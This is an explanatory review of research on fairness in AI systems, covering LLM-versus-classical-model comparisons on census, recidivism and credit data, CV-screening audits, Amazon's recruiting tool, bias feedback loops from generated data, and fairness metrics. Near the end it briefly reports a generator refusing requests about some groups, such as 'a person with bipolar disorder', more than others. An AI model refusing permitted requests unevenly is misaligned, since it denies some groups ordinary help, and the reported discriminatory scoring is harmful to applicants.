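Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with two classical models: a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a small neural network. They used three standard datasets:

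- Adult contains people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000.
- COMPAS contains defendants, and the task is to predict who reoffended within two years. The rows include the original COMPAS tool's risk rating, so every model could copy bias from it.
- German Credit contains bank customers, and the task is to separate good credit risks from bad ones.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 46% of the men in Adult and 6.5% of the women. That alone doesn't prove bias, because more of the men really had high incomes. But among people who did earn over $50,000, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted a high income for 84% of the men and only 36% of the women, a gap of 48 percentage points. The table shows how this gap changed and, for COMPAS, gives the equivalent gap among defendants who did not reoffend. Positive numbers mean that the model made more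 errors for women or African American defendants.

| Model | Adult: gap by sex | COMPAS: gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 48 points | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5, no examples, sex or race left out | 27 points | 16 points |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples in the prompt | 27 points | 21 points |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with flipped labels | −4 points | −8 points |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 7 points | 15 points |
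| Neural network | 12 points | 20 points |

Leaving out sex and race reduced the gaps a lot, so GPT-3.5 had been using them directly. Much of the gap in the Adult dataset remained, perhaps because its rows also list each person's role in the family, such as husband or wife.

Flipping the labels of the examples, so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa, almost closed the gap on Adult. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias lies within the model. However, accuracy on Adult fell to 68% for women and 61% for men, and on COMPAS it fell below 50% for both groups. A model that is wrong that often can have small gaps because it no longer distinguishes between people, so the results without examples are better evidence.

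The same problem occurs on German Credit, where GPT-3.5 without examples had almost no gap between men and women only because it rated 98% of customers as good risks. Its accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men, about what guessing would achieve.

Fine-tuning on all the training data brought GPT-3.5's gaps below the neural network's, although according to the paper's abstract they stayed larger than those of classical models. In Adult, the gap narrowed because the share of high-earning women whom GPT-3.5 recognised rose from 36% to about 54%, while the share of high-earning men fell from 84% to 61%. On COMPAS, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the neural network, at about 61% against 66%.

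### Scores behind the answers

Banks and courts often want a probability instead of a yes or no. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on this, using ten facts about each person from a 2018 US census survey. They offered two answers, A for an income below $50,000 and B for one above it, and turned the model's probabilities into a score:

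score for B = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team also swapped the order of the answers and averaged the two scores. The language models were given no examples. For comparison, the team trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, on data from 1.5 million people.

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did. GPT-4o mini gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner 85% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90% for XGBoost. But its scores were off by an average of 24 percentage points, against 3 points for logistic regression and almost none for XGBoost. Post-trained models generally gave scores that were too extreme, with many near 0 or 1. Asking for a probability in words worked better, reducing GPT-4o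 mini's average error to 5 points and raising its accuracy from 74% to 78%.

In some models, the same score also corresponded to different real chances of a high income for different groups. The post-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower, on average, than Asian people with the same real chance. If its scores were correct for Asian people, a Black person would need a real chance of roughly 67% to pass a cut-off of 0.5. This was the largest gap, and most other models had much smaller ones. Some base models favoured Black people instead.

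### Newer models on the same tables

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of GPT-4o-mini and four types of classical model, using Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit card customers. They tested both kinds of model on people left out of the training data. The table shows the results before any attempt to reduce bias. The approval gap is the difference in how often two groups get the favourable prediction.

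| Task | Approval gap: classical | Approval gap: GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy: classical | Accuracy: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 18.1 points | 26.2 points | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Adult, by race | 9.8 points | 21.3 points | 84.9% | 76.7% |
| COMPAS, by sex | 28.4 points | 23.6 points | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| COMPAS, by race | 28.7 points | 60.8 points | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Credit, by sex | 2.1 points | 8.7 points | 81.3% | 77.9% |
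| Credit, by age | 5.3 points | 1.8 points | 81.3% | 77.9% |

GPT-4o-mini had the larger gap on four of the six tasks. The most striking result was on COMPAS, where its gap by race was twice as large although the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. An employer or court that compared them only on accuracy would miss this difference.

More capable models were not fairer. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on the Adult dataset (83% against 77%), but both had a gap of 26 percentage points between the approval rates for men and women. GPT-5's rates of correctly identifying high earners differed by 32 points between men and women, compared with 18 for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for the classical models. DeepSeek-v3.2 had an approval gap of 44.5 points.

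Adding sixteen random examples to the prompt made GPT-4o-mini's approval gap smaller than the classical models' on three of the six tasks, but lowered its accuracy on the credit data from 78% to between 64% and 67%. When eight bias-reduction methods were applied to each family of models, the classical models' average approval gap was 48% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's. Fine-tuning a language model on the full training data worked much better than giving it examples, but did not make it significantly fairer than the classical models.

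Together with the GPT-3.5 results, this suggests that much of the extra unfairness comes from using a language model without task data. A language model trained on the same records does about as well as a classical model. This is consistent with the biography experiments by Steed and colleagues, where the fine-tuning data predicted a classifier's bias better than the pretrained model did.

Several earlier studies reported good results for language models with carefully chosen examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the test data, which contained equal numbers of each group and each label. In the real data, men earn over $50,000 more often than women, so even a perfect classifier would have an approval gap. A balanced test removes that difference and makes every model look fairer. When the team tested the same methods on a realistic mix of people, the average approval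 gap was 138% larger.

### CV audits with opposite results

Researchers often audit hiring tools with a method used to study human employers. They submit the same application under different names and check whether the outcome changes.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that language models favoured White names in most tests. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to rank 554 CVs by how similar their numbers were to those of 571 job descriptions across nine occupations. The top tenth of CVs contained significantly more White names in 85.1% of tests and significantly more Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and female names in 11.1%. White men's names were favoured over Black men's names in every test. These percentages show how often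 a difference was detectable, not how large it was, and with more than three million comparisons even a small difference can be detected.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had eight language models rate applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. They used 801 real applications, including transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each by changing the applicant's apparent race and gender. Women scored higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones. The 2024 paper calls the differences moderate, and the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the models as slightly favouring women and non-White candidates.

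An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found bias in favour of some groups and against others. Their summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), describes how five models scored about 361,000 artificial CVs with random qualifications on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more than White men with the same qualifications, White women 0.22 points more and Black men 0.30 points less. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

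These figures also show how an audit by race alone can miss a bias. If the four groups are the same size, Black candidates score on average only 0.07 points below White candidates, because the bonus for Black women offsets most of the penalty for Black men.

### Does the model, the task or the choice of names explain the conflict?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models the same 24,024 pairs of artificial applicants for real entry-level jobs and required a yes-or-no answer. Each pair had one Black and one White name. GPT-3.5 answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White names and 1.92 points more often for those with male names. A large field experiment with human employers had found a 1.6-point advantage for White names. The 13 other models, all from 2024 or later, had either no significant racial gap or one in favour of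 Black names; the largest, in a small Llama model, was 3.01 points. None of the later models tested for gender significantly favoured men. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

So the model matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because three of the audits tested GPT-3.5 and got three different results.

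| Audit | What GPT-3.5 received | Its answer | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications | Summary and ratings from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured minorities |
| VoxDev | Artificial CVs | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Favoured Black women, penalised Black men |
| Gao and colleagues | Artificial profiles for entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favoured men | Favoured White names |

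The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. Minor changes of wording probably don't explain the conflicting results, because the pattern persisted when Gaebler and colleagues rephrased their prompt, removed the interviews, told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination rules, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The audits differed much more in the type of job, the material about the applicant and the form of the answer, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

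The choice of names alone can reverse a result. In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in Dolma, an open text collection, to reflect the US population. When they used White and Black names that were equally common in Dolma, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore respond more to how familiar a name is than to the race it suggests. That wouldn't help a real applicant with a rare name, but it changes what we can conclude from the audit about the cause.

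Language models can score a CV differently just because it has a name on it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared otherwise identical CVs with a man's name, a woman's name or no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either name than with none, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name. An audit that compared only men with women would miss both effects.

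Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods first reversed a bias towards White and male applicants, then reduced the reversed bias. This is plausible, since post-training also made OLMo 3 write about women more often. But their evidence for the earlier bias is a single model from 2023, and the teaching audit, in which women scored higher, included two models of about the same age, Claude 2 and Claude Instant. Gaebler and colleagues also offer post-training only as a hypothesis. None of these audits tested it directly by giving the same CVs to a base model and its post-trained version, though researchers have made that comparison with stories.

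### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case of bias in a hiring model trained on a company's own records. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team had been building the tool since 2014 and that it gave applicants one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), it had learned from CVs that Amazon received over ten years, most of which came from men.

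By 2015, Amazon knew that its automated hiring tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs fairly. ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* explains that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges. These terms are only spuriously correlated with suitability for software jobs. A model that looks for CVs like those in its training data will favour people who resemble the existing workforce.

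Amazon edited the tool to treat such words as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company could not be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and gave up on it by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the version of Dastin's story in Arab News (2018) adds that the tool's results were almost random.

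Language models have the same problem with indirect clues as classical models. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

The source of the bias is different, though. Amazon could find the cause in its own records, and in principle could have balanced them or chosen a better label. An employer that uses a language model has no such records to inspect, because the bias comes mostly from general text and the developer's post-training. The model may also favour a different group from the one the employer's own history would lead it to expect. Amazon's tool penalised women, while most of the language models in the later audits favoured them. The reports on Amazon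 don't give the size of the penalty, so nobody can tell which bias was larger.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Swapping applicants' names can't show which family of models is fairer. A classical model that uses only qualifications and years of experience never sees the name, so the swap would not change its decisions, even if those features put women at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would give both models the same training data and the same information about the same applicants. The applicants would be a realistic mix of people, and the cut-offs would be set so that both models select the same share of them.

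The fine-tuning experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, because both kinds of model learned from the same records. In their zero-shot tests, and in those of Cruz and colleagues, only the classical models received task data. Those tests therefore measure what a user gets from an off-the-shelf language model, which is a practical but different question. In their main comparisons, neither Liu and colleagues nor Li, Zhang and colleagues matched how often the two kinds of model gave the favourable answer. The gap between groups can be misleading when a model approves almost everyone, as the German Credit results show.

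*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) directly compares several language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring, using the CVs of real candidates who stated their race or gender. It reports differences in accuracy and fairness, and argues that hiring can be fair without being less accurate. However, the paper comes from a company that sells hiring software, so an independent team should repeat the test.

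## Does training on generated data make bias grow?

Generated text and images end up on the web, where the next crawl collects them. Classifiers can also affect their own training data. If people let a program tag their photographs and then post them with the tags, a later version of the program may learn from those tags. In both cases, one model's errors become part of the next model's data. Bias has grown in some experiments that repeat this cycle over several rounds, but in others it has stayed level or shrunk.

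### A 75/25 split over several rounds

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a loop in which each round adds new examples to the existing dataset, some from people and some from the current model. In their example, two thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but the photographs don't show which are which. A classifier that picks the more likely label labels all of them nurses. If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that draws each label at random, with a 67% chance of "nurse", leaves the share unchanged.

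The same arithmetic applies to a generator. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of engineers, 750 of which show men, and each round adds another 1,000. The table gives men's share of the dataset.

| Source of the new pictures | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that samples from its probabilities | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model that samples with guidance | 75% | 82.5% | 86.9% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
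| Model that always gives the likeliest answer | 75% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Half from that model, half from people | 75% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

The second row uses the ideal guidance formula at w = 1, with men and women equally common overall. In the second and third rows, men's share keeps climbing towards 100%. In the last row it cannot pass 87.5%, because half of the new pictures always have the original split.

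Sampling preserves each group's share only on average. If each round's output replaces the old data instead of joining it, chance errors accumulate. With 1,000 pictures per round, a men's share that starts at 75% would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points after one round and about 13 after 100. If a group disappears by chance, it can't return in later rounds.

Real models also learn their data imperfectly. Let δ be the largest gap between a model's bias and the bias of its training data, and suppose that people add m examples per round and the model adds k. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, after any number of rounds, the model's bias differs from that of the original data by at most

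(m + k) / m × δ

In a simplified version of the argument, if the dataset has drifted by E, the next model can drift by at most E + δ, where δ is the model's own error. Each round adds m human examples, which have no drift, and k examples generated by the model. The dataset therefore settles where E = k / (m + k) × (E + δ), which gives E = (k / m) × δ. Adding δ gives the limit for the model, (m + k) / m × δ. If the model supplies half of the new data, the limit is 2δ, and if it supplies 80%, the limit is 5δ. Without new human data, m is zero and there is no limit.

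The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. Its limit is also not very informative for a model that always gives the most likely answer. In the engineer example, δ would be 25 points, so even if people produced half the new data, the limit would be 50 points, which would put men's share above 100%.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments. In the first, they trained a classifier on 50,000 small images of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. They then retrained it for up to 90 rounds, adding 5,000 images each round. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half.

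The drift was small even though this classifier always gave its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with an earlier conjecture about classifiers that fit their training labels perfectly, including the odd ones. It holds that the predictions of such classifiers on unclear images vary in roughly the same proportions as the training labels, much as if they were sampling. The classifier also became more accurate because its dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer may have a good reason to retrain on such data despite the added bias.

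The second experiment used imSitu, the collection with the cooking photographs. Among activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the people in the data were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when it labelled half. Predictions for activities that mostly showed men also became more male. Most of the amplification came from the first model, before any feedback, and the loop then added five to seven percentage points of a possible ten.

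In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, and then trained on a mix of completions, 80% its own and 20% human. One version chose words by nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words, which together have a 90% probability. The other used beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation. Human completions contained 0.1 quotation marks on average. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the bound.

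Toxicity fell instead, from 23% in the human text to 14.5% in the first models' output. It ended at that same level with nucleus sampling and at 11.5% with beam search. So training on generated data can increase a model's departure from the human text in either direction. If a chatbot writes about more women than its training text does, as some OLMo models do, training on its stories could increase the number of women further.

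Taori and Hashimoto made beam search more stable by training the model for five times as many steps, until it nearly memorised its data. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the share of memorised output rose from 11% to 25%.

### Loops with little or no new human data

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested a harsher loop, in which each model learned only from the previous model's output. They trained chains of classifiers, chains of generators, and both together. The generators were variational autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them.

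Men made up 42% of the original celebrity photographs in CelebA, but 0% of the generated faces within ten rounds. However, an attribute classifier trained on real photographs counted the men. By the time it found none, the generated images were too degraded to be useful for training, so the classifier may have been labelling faces with no clear gender.

The majority group didn't always become more common. Slightly more than half of the celebrities in CelebA are labelled "attractive", yet the generated faces moved towards "unattractive". Generators trained on red and green handwritten digits eventually drew something like an 8 every time, but the two colours stayed roughly balanced.

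The experiment also showed that an auditor with only the newest data would miss the loop's effects. When Wyllie and colleagues checked each classifier against labels from the previous one, it seemed almost 100% accurate and equally reliable for both groups. But measured against the original labels, accuracy on the coloured digits had dropped by 10 to 15% over 40 rounds, and the gaps between groups had widened.

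In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report a similar pattern in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on about 28,000 of the BIOS biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

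To measure bias, the team gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two occupations. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy for men and for women, averaged over occupations with more weight on large differences.

| Training text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
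| Continued biographies | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued biographies, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gender gap didn't grow in the control with human text, which rules out repeated training as the cause. The model's score on a general knowledge test still fell. With continued biographies, the gap for attorneys rose from 21 points in men's favour to 49. The other option for attorneys was "paralegal", so the model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals.

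The recovery in the third row is probably not a real improvement. By the last round, the model's accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it did about as well as guessing on the knowledge test. Results for single occupations also varied widely. The gap for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between two rounds. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

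The result is different when a model builds on its own output without being retrained. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had the language model Gemma 2 write new instructions based on its earlier ones for three generations. On one measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first instructions had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The output seemed to drift towards the model's own level of bias, although on a second measure the high starting level hardly changed. With retraining, the model's own level can change too.

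### Replacing real images with generated ones

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested a single round of contamination on a larger scale. They took two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and CC3M (about 2.8 million images), and used Stable Diffusion to generate a new image for each caption. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real images with generated ones. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on each version of CC3M, and two captioning models on the versions of COCO.

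In one test, OpenCLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption. As the share of generated images in its training data grew, the gap in success between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of all tests on OpenCLIP showed no clear trend.

The captioning results were just as mixed. The team measured how much better a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from human ones, after removing words that state it directly. One captioning model's score rose from 1.1 with real images to 3.1 with only generated images, while the other's was 2.2 in both cases. The second model's score for gender rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when a fifth of the images were generated, then fell to 2.2 when all of them were.

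Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the real images were already very skewed, so similarly skewed generated images might change little. In one part of COCO, for example, people with lighter skin outnumber those with darker skin by nine to one. Second, Stable Diffusion tends to blur faces in groups, and a model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

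Their choice of prompts may also matter. Stable Diffusion added very little gender bias when Seshadri and colleagues prompted it with captions from its training data. People who type "a photo of an engineer" and post the result would probably add more bias to the web than this experiment did.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a loop of up to ten rounds for image classifiers. They kept the original images throughout, added generated images from at most the last three rounds, and filtered out poor ones. The results depended on the dataset and the classifier:

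- On coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate, and a skew in the original colours made no consistent difference. One network, VGG-19, improved on its weakest groups when the colours were balanced and got worse on them when they weren't.
- On small photographs of 20 broad categories, accuracy often fell while some gaps between subgroups narrowed. Classifiers that started from a pretrained network got worse faster.
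- On photographs where objects nearly always appear in the same surroundings, classifiers came to rely less on the background, although accuracy tended to fall.

As with GPT-3.5's flipped labels, smaller gaps are weak evidence of fairness when accuracy is falling.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in how much human data they kept. Wyllie and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture greatly slowed the decline. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety in generated text but didn't stop it. But human data isn't enough by itself. On imSitu, raising its share of the new examples from 20% to 50% lowered the final figure only from 97% to 95%. In the continued biographies, the gender gap grew even though people had written nearly half of the text.

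The way models choose their output explains more of the imSitu result. The first model was already 20 points away from its data, and limiting the growth of such a large error to a factor of two or five gives almost no protection. With the same share of human text, models using nucleus sampling stayed much closer to their starting point than models using beam search. Sampling therefore gives generators an advantage over classifiers that pick the top label, but strong guidance or a low temperature would remove much of it.

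Poor image quality can reduce or increase bias. Blurred faces may have weakened gender bias in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, while the autoencoders' poor images seem to have removed whole groups. Better generators would preserve those groups but lose the accidental benefit of blurring.

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these influences in a formula, which they present as a conjecture. Each round multiplies bias by

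A = (1 − γ) × (1 + d + a × (1 − q) + b × u)

where γ is the classifier's ability to resist bias, d reflects the bias in the dataset, q is the quality of the generated images, u is how far the generator favours common kinds of image, and a and b are constants. Bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. At a constant A of 1.05, it would be 63% higher after ten rounds. But the team didn't measure these quantities separately, and the formula has no term for the share of human data, which matters a great deal in the other experiments.

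Selection may matter most outside the laboratory. Taori and Hashimoto assume that all of a model's output enters the next dataset, but people post the pictures they like and developers filter what they collect. Suppose a generator reproduces the mix in its training data exactly, each round's selected pictures replace the previous dataset, and pictures of female engineers are only 90% as likely to be kept as pictures of male ones. Selection alone would raise men's share of the engineer pictures from 75% to about 84% in five rounds. Selection can also counter bias. When Wyllie and colleagues chose training batches with more equal numbers from each group, the generators kept a better balance, although on CelebA this didn't fully prevent the decline.

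## How do fairness tests for classifiers and for generators differ?

Fairness tests for classifiers compare decisions about people, usually alongside a record of what those people later did. An open prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" involves no decision about a person and has no right answer, so tests for generators compare the output with a reference distribution or compare outputs for different groups.

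### Four measures on one table of loans

Suppose a bank's classifier decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups, and the bank knows who would repay. (In reality, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Would default, rejected | 32 | 48 |

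Four common measures give different verdicts on these decisions:

- Demographic parity requires P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The bank approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points.
- The ratio of selection rates divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 44 / 56 ≈ 0.79. A US rule of thumb for hiring treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
- Equalised odds requires P(approved | would repay) to be the same in both groups, and P(approved | would default) as well. The bank approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group, so it passes exactly.
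- Calibration within groups requires P(would repay | score s, group) = s for every score and group. Say the classifier gave everyone it approved a score of 80% and everyone it rejected a score of 20%. Both scores are right for the 200 applicants as a whole. But 86% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 73% in group B.

The verdicts conflict because the base rates differ: 60% of group A would repay and 40% of group B. Let r be a group's base rate, t the approval rate among people who would repay and f the approval rate among those who would default. Then

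approval rate = f + (t − f) × r

odds that an approved applicant repays = (t / f) × r / (1 − r)

Equalised odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. If r differs between the groups, their approval rates can match only if t = f, which means the bank ignores the ability to repay. Their repayment odds can match only if the bank never approves anyone who would default. Even a perfect classifier would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, giving a selection ratio of 0.67, which is worse than that of the flawed classifier in the table.

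Testers therefore have to choose a measure, and Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, suggests basing the choice on how the decision affects people. If the decision gives help, they compare how often each group is wrongly denied it, and if it punishes, how often each group is wrongly punished. In this scheme, equal selection rates suit job screening but not disease prediction.

### What an open prompt leaves out

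All of these measures also work for a language model that approves loans or scores CVs, because it makes the same kind of decision as a classifier. They don't apply when a model draws an engineer or writes a story. Equalised odds, calibration and worst-group accuracy all require right answers, which these tasks don't have. There are also no applicants, so there is no approval rate to compare between groups.

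The tester of a generator also has no fixed population. The bank's 200 applicants are a definite set of people, but users can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so the result depends on which requests the tester picks. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) demonstrated this in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*. They had one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. When it continued stories, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of the texts for all four groups, a rate that a typical audit would flag. When it wrote HR memos, the rate was below 5% for all four groups, so an auditor could have correctly reported either result, depending on the task used.

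Bouchard found the same dependence on a larger scale, using about 25,000 responses from each of five models to each of five sets of prompts. Results varied far more between sets of prompts for a single model than between models. A ranking of chatbots by bias may therefore depend more on the prompts used than on the chatbots.

### Distance from a reference

The simplest replacement for an approval rate is a count of who appears in the output. With more than two groups, testers need a way to combine the differences, and a common choice is total variation distance:

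TVD = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where p is a group's share of the output, q is its share in the reference distribution, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is the share of the output that would have to switch groups to match the reference.

Suppose the engineers a generator depicts are 70% White, 10% Black, 15% Asian and 5% from other groups. The distance from equal shares of 25% is ½ × (45 + 15 + 10 + 20) = 45%. The distance from a workforce that is 60% White, 10% Black, 20% Asian and 10% other is ½ × (10 + 0 + 5 + 5) = 10%. The distance is also the same whether the generator amplifies or dampens a disparity by a given amount.

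Testers use the same formula to measure associations in text. For one measure Bouchard describes, they count how often each word on a list of stereotyped words occurs in texts that mention women and in texts that mention men, then average the words' distances from an even split.

Classifier tests often have a cut-off, such as 0.8 for selection ratios, but Smith and colleagues found that most studies of image generators don't. These studies define an ideal and measure how far the model is from it, without setting a maximum acceptable distance. They can therefore show that one generator is closer to the ideal than another, but not whether either passes or fails.

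### Changing only the group

A tester can avoid choosing a reference distribution by sending the model two prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The CV audits with swapped names did this for decisions, where the tester subtracts one score from the other. Long answers are harder to compare. If two answers differ only in "he" and "she", they should count as identical, so Bouchard hides such words before measuring how similar the texts are.

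Another option is to compare tone. An automatic scorer rates each answer from 0 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), and the tester calculates

tone gap = average over all cut-offs c of |P(tone > c | group 1) − P(tone > c | group 2)|

If 70% of the answers about one group and 60% of those about the other score above 0.5, the gap at that cut-off is 10 percentage points. Averaging the gap over every cut-off catches differences that a comparison of mean scores would miss. For example, the answers about one group might all be neutral, while half of those about the other are gushing and half are hostile.

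A chatbot's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so some of the difference between paired answers is due to chance. To account for this, *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) proposes FiSCo, a method that compares answers claim by claim and then tests statistically whether answers for different groups differ more than answers for the same group do. In the paper's experiments, FiSCo was less affected by random variation than existing measures.

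Testing with paired prompts assumes that the group mentioned in the prompt shouldn't affect the response. That assumption is reasonable for a CV summary, but medical advice may rightly depend on a patient's sex, as Bouchard points out.

### Question sets

Some tests give a generative model a classifier's task by asking it questions that each have a right answer. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A question in its style might describe a student and a pensioner setting up their phones and ask who found it difficult, with the options "the student", "the pensioner" and "can't be determined". In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't include enough information to tell, so "can't be determined" is the right answer. In the other version, an extra sentence identifies the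 person, and the right answer sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

The bias score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of stereotyped choices among the answers that name a person. Suppose a model answers "can't be determined" to 90 of 100 questions and picks the stereotyped person in eight of the other ten. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, close to the ideal of zero. A model that always named somebody, with the same preference for the stereotype, would score 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that a model has weak stereotypes or that it rarely commits itself. It also reveals little about who appears in the model's stories, where "can't be determined" is not an option.

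A model can also do well on such tests by treating everyone alike when it shouldn't. Stanford researchers built a benchmark of cases in which a good answer has to distinguish between groups, and tested ten language models on it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, two of the models scored almost a perfect 1 on popular fairness benchmarks but rarely got above 0.75 on the new one. Popular methods for reducing bias made the results worse. Gemini made a similar mistake when it drew female popes.

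### Differences in quality and access

Some tests measure whether a generator works equally well for everyone, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity. Testers might compare, for example, how closely images match prompts about different groups. Most of these studies treat any gap above zero as unfair without allowing for chance, so a small gap they count as unfair may be noise.

A model may also refuse requests about one group more often than requests about another. Smith and colleagues mention an image generator that declined to draw "a person with bipolar disorder" because the request might break its content policy. Audits often drop refusals as missing data, which can hide the problem. If a chatbot answers every question about one religion and half of those about another, and its answers are equally friendly, an audit of tone alone will find no gap. For this reason, Vladimirova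 and colleagues want developers to publish refusal rates by group.

### When the prompt names the gender

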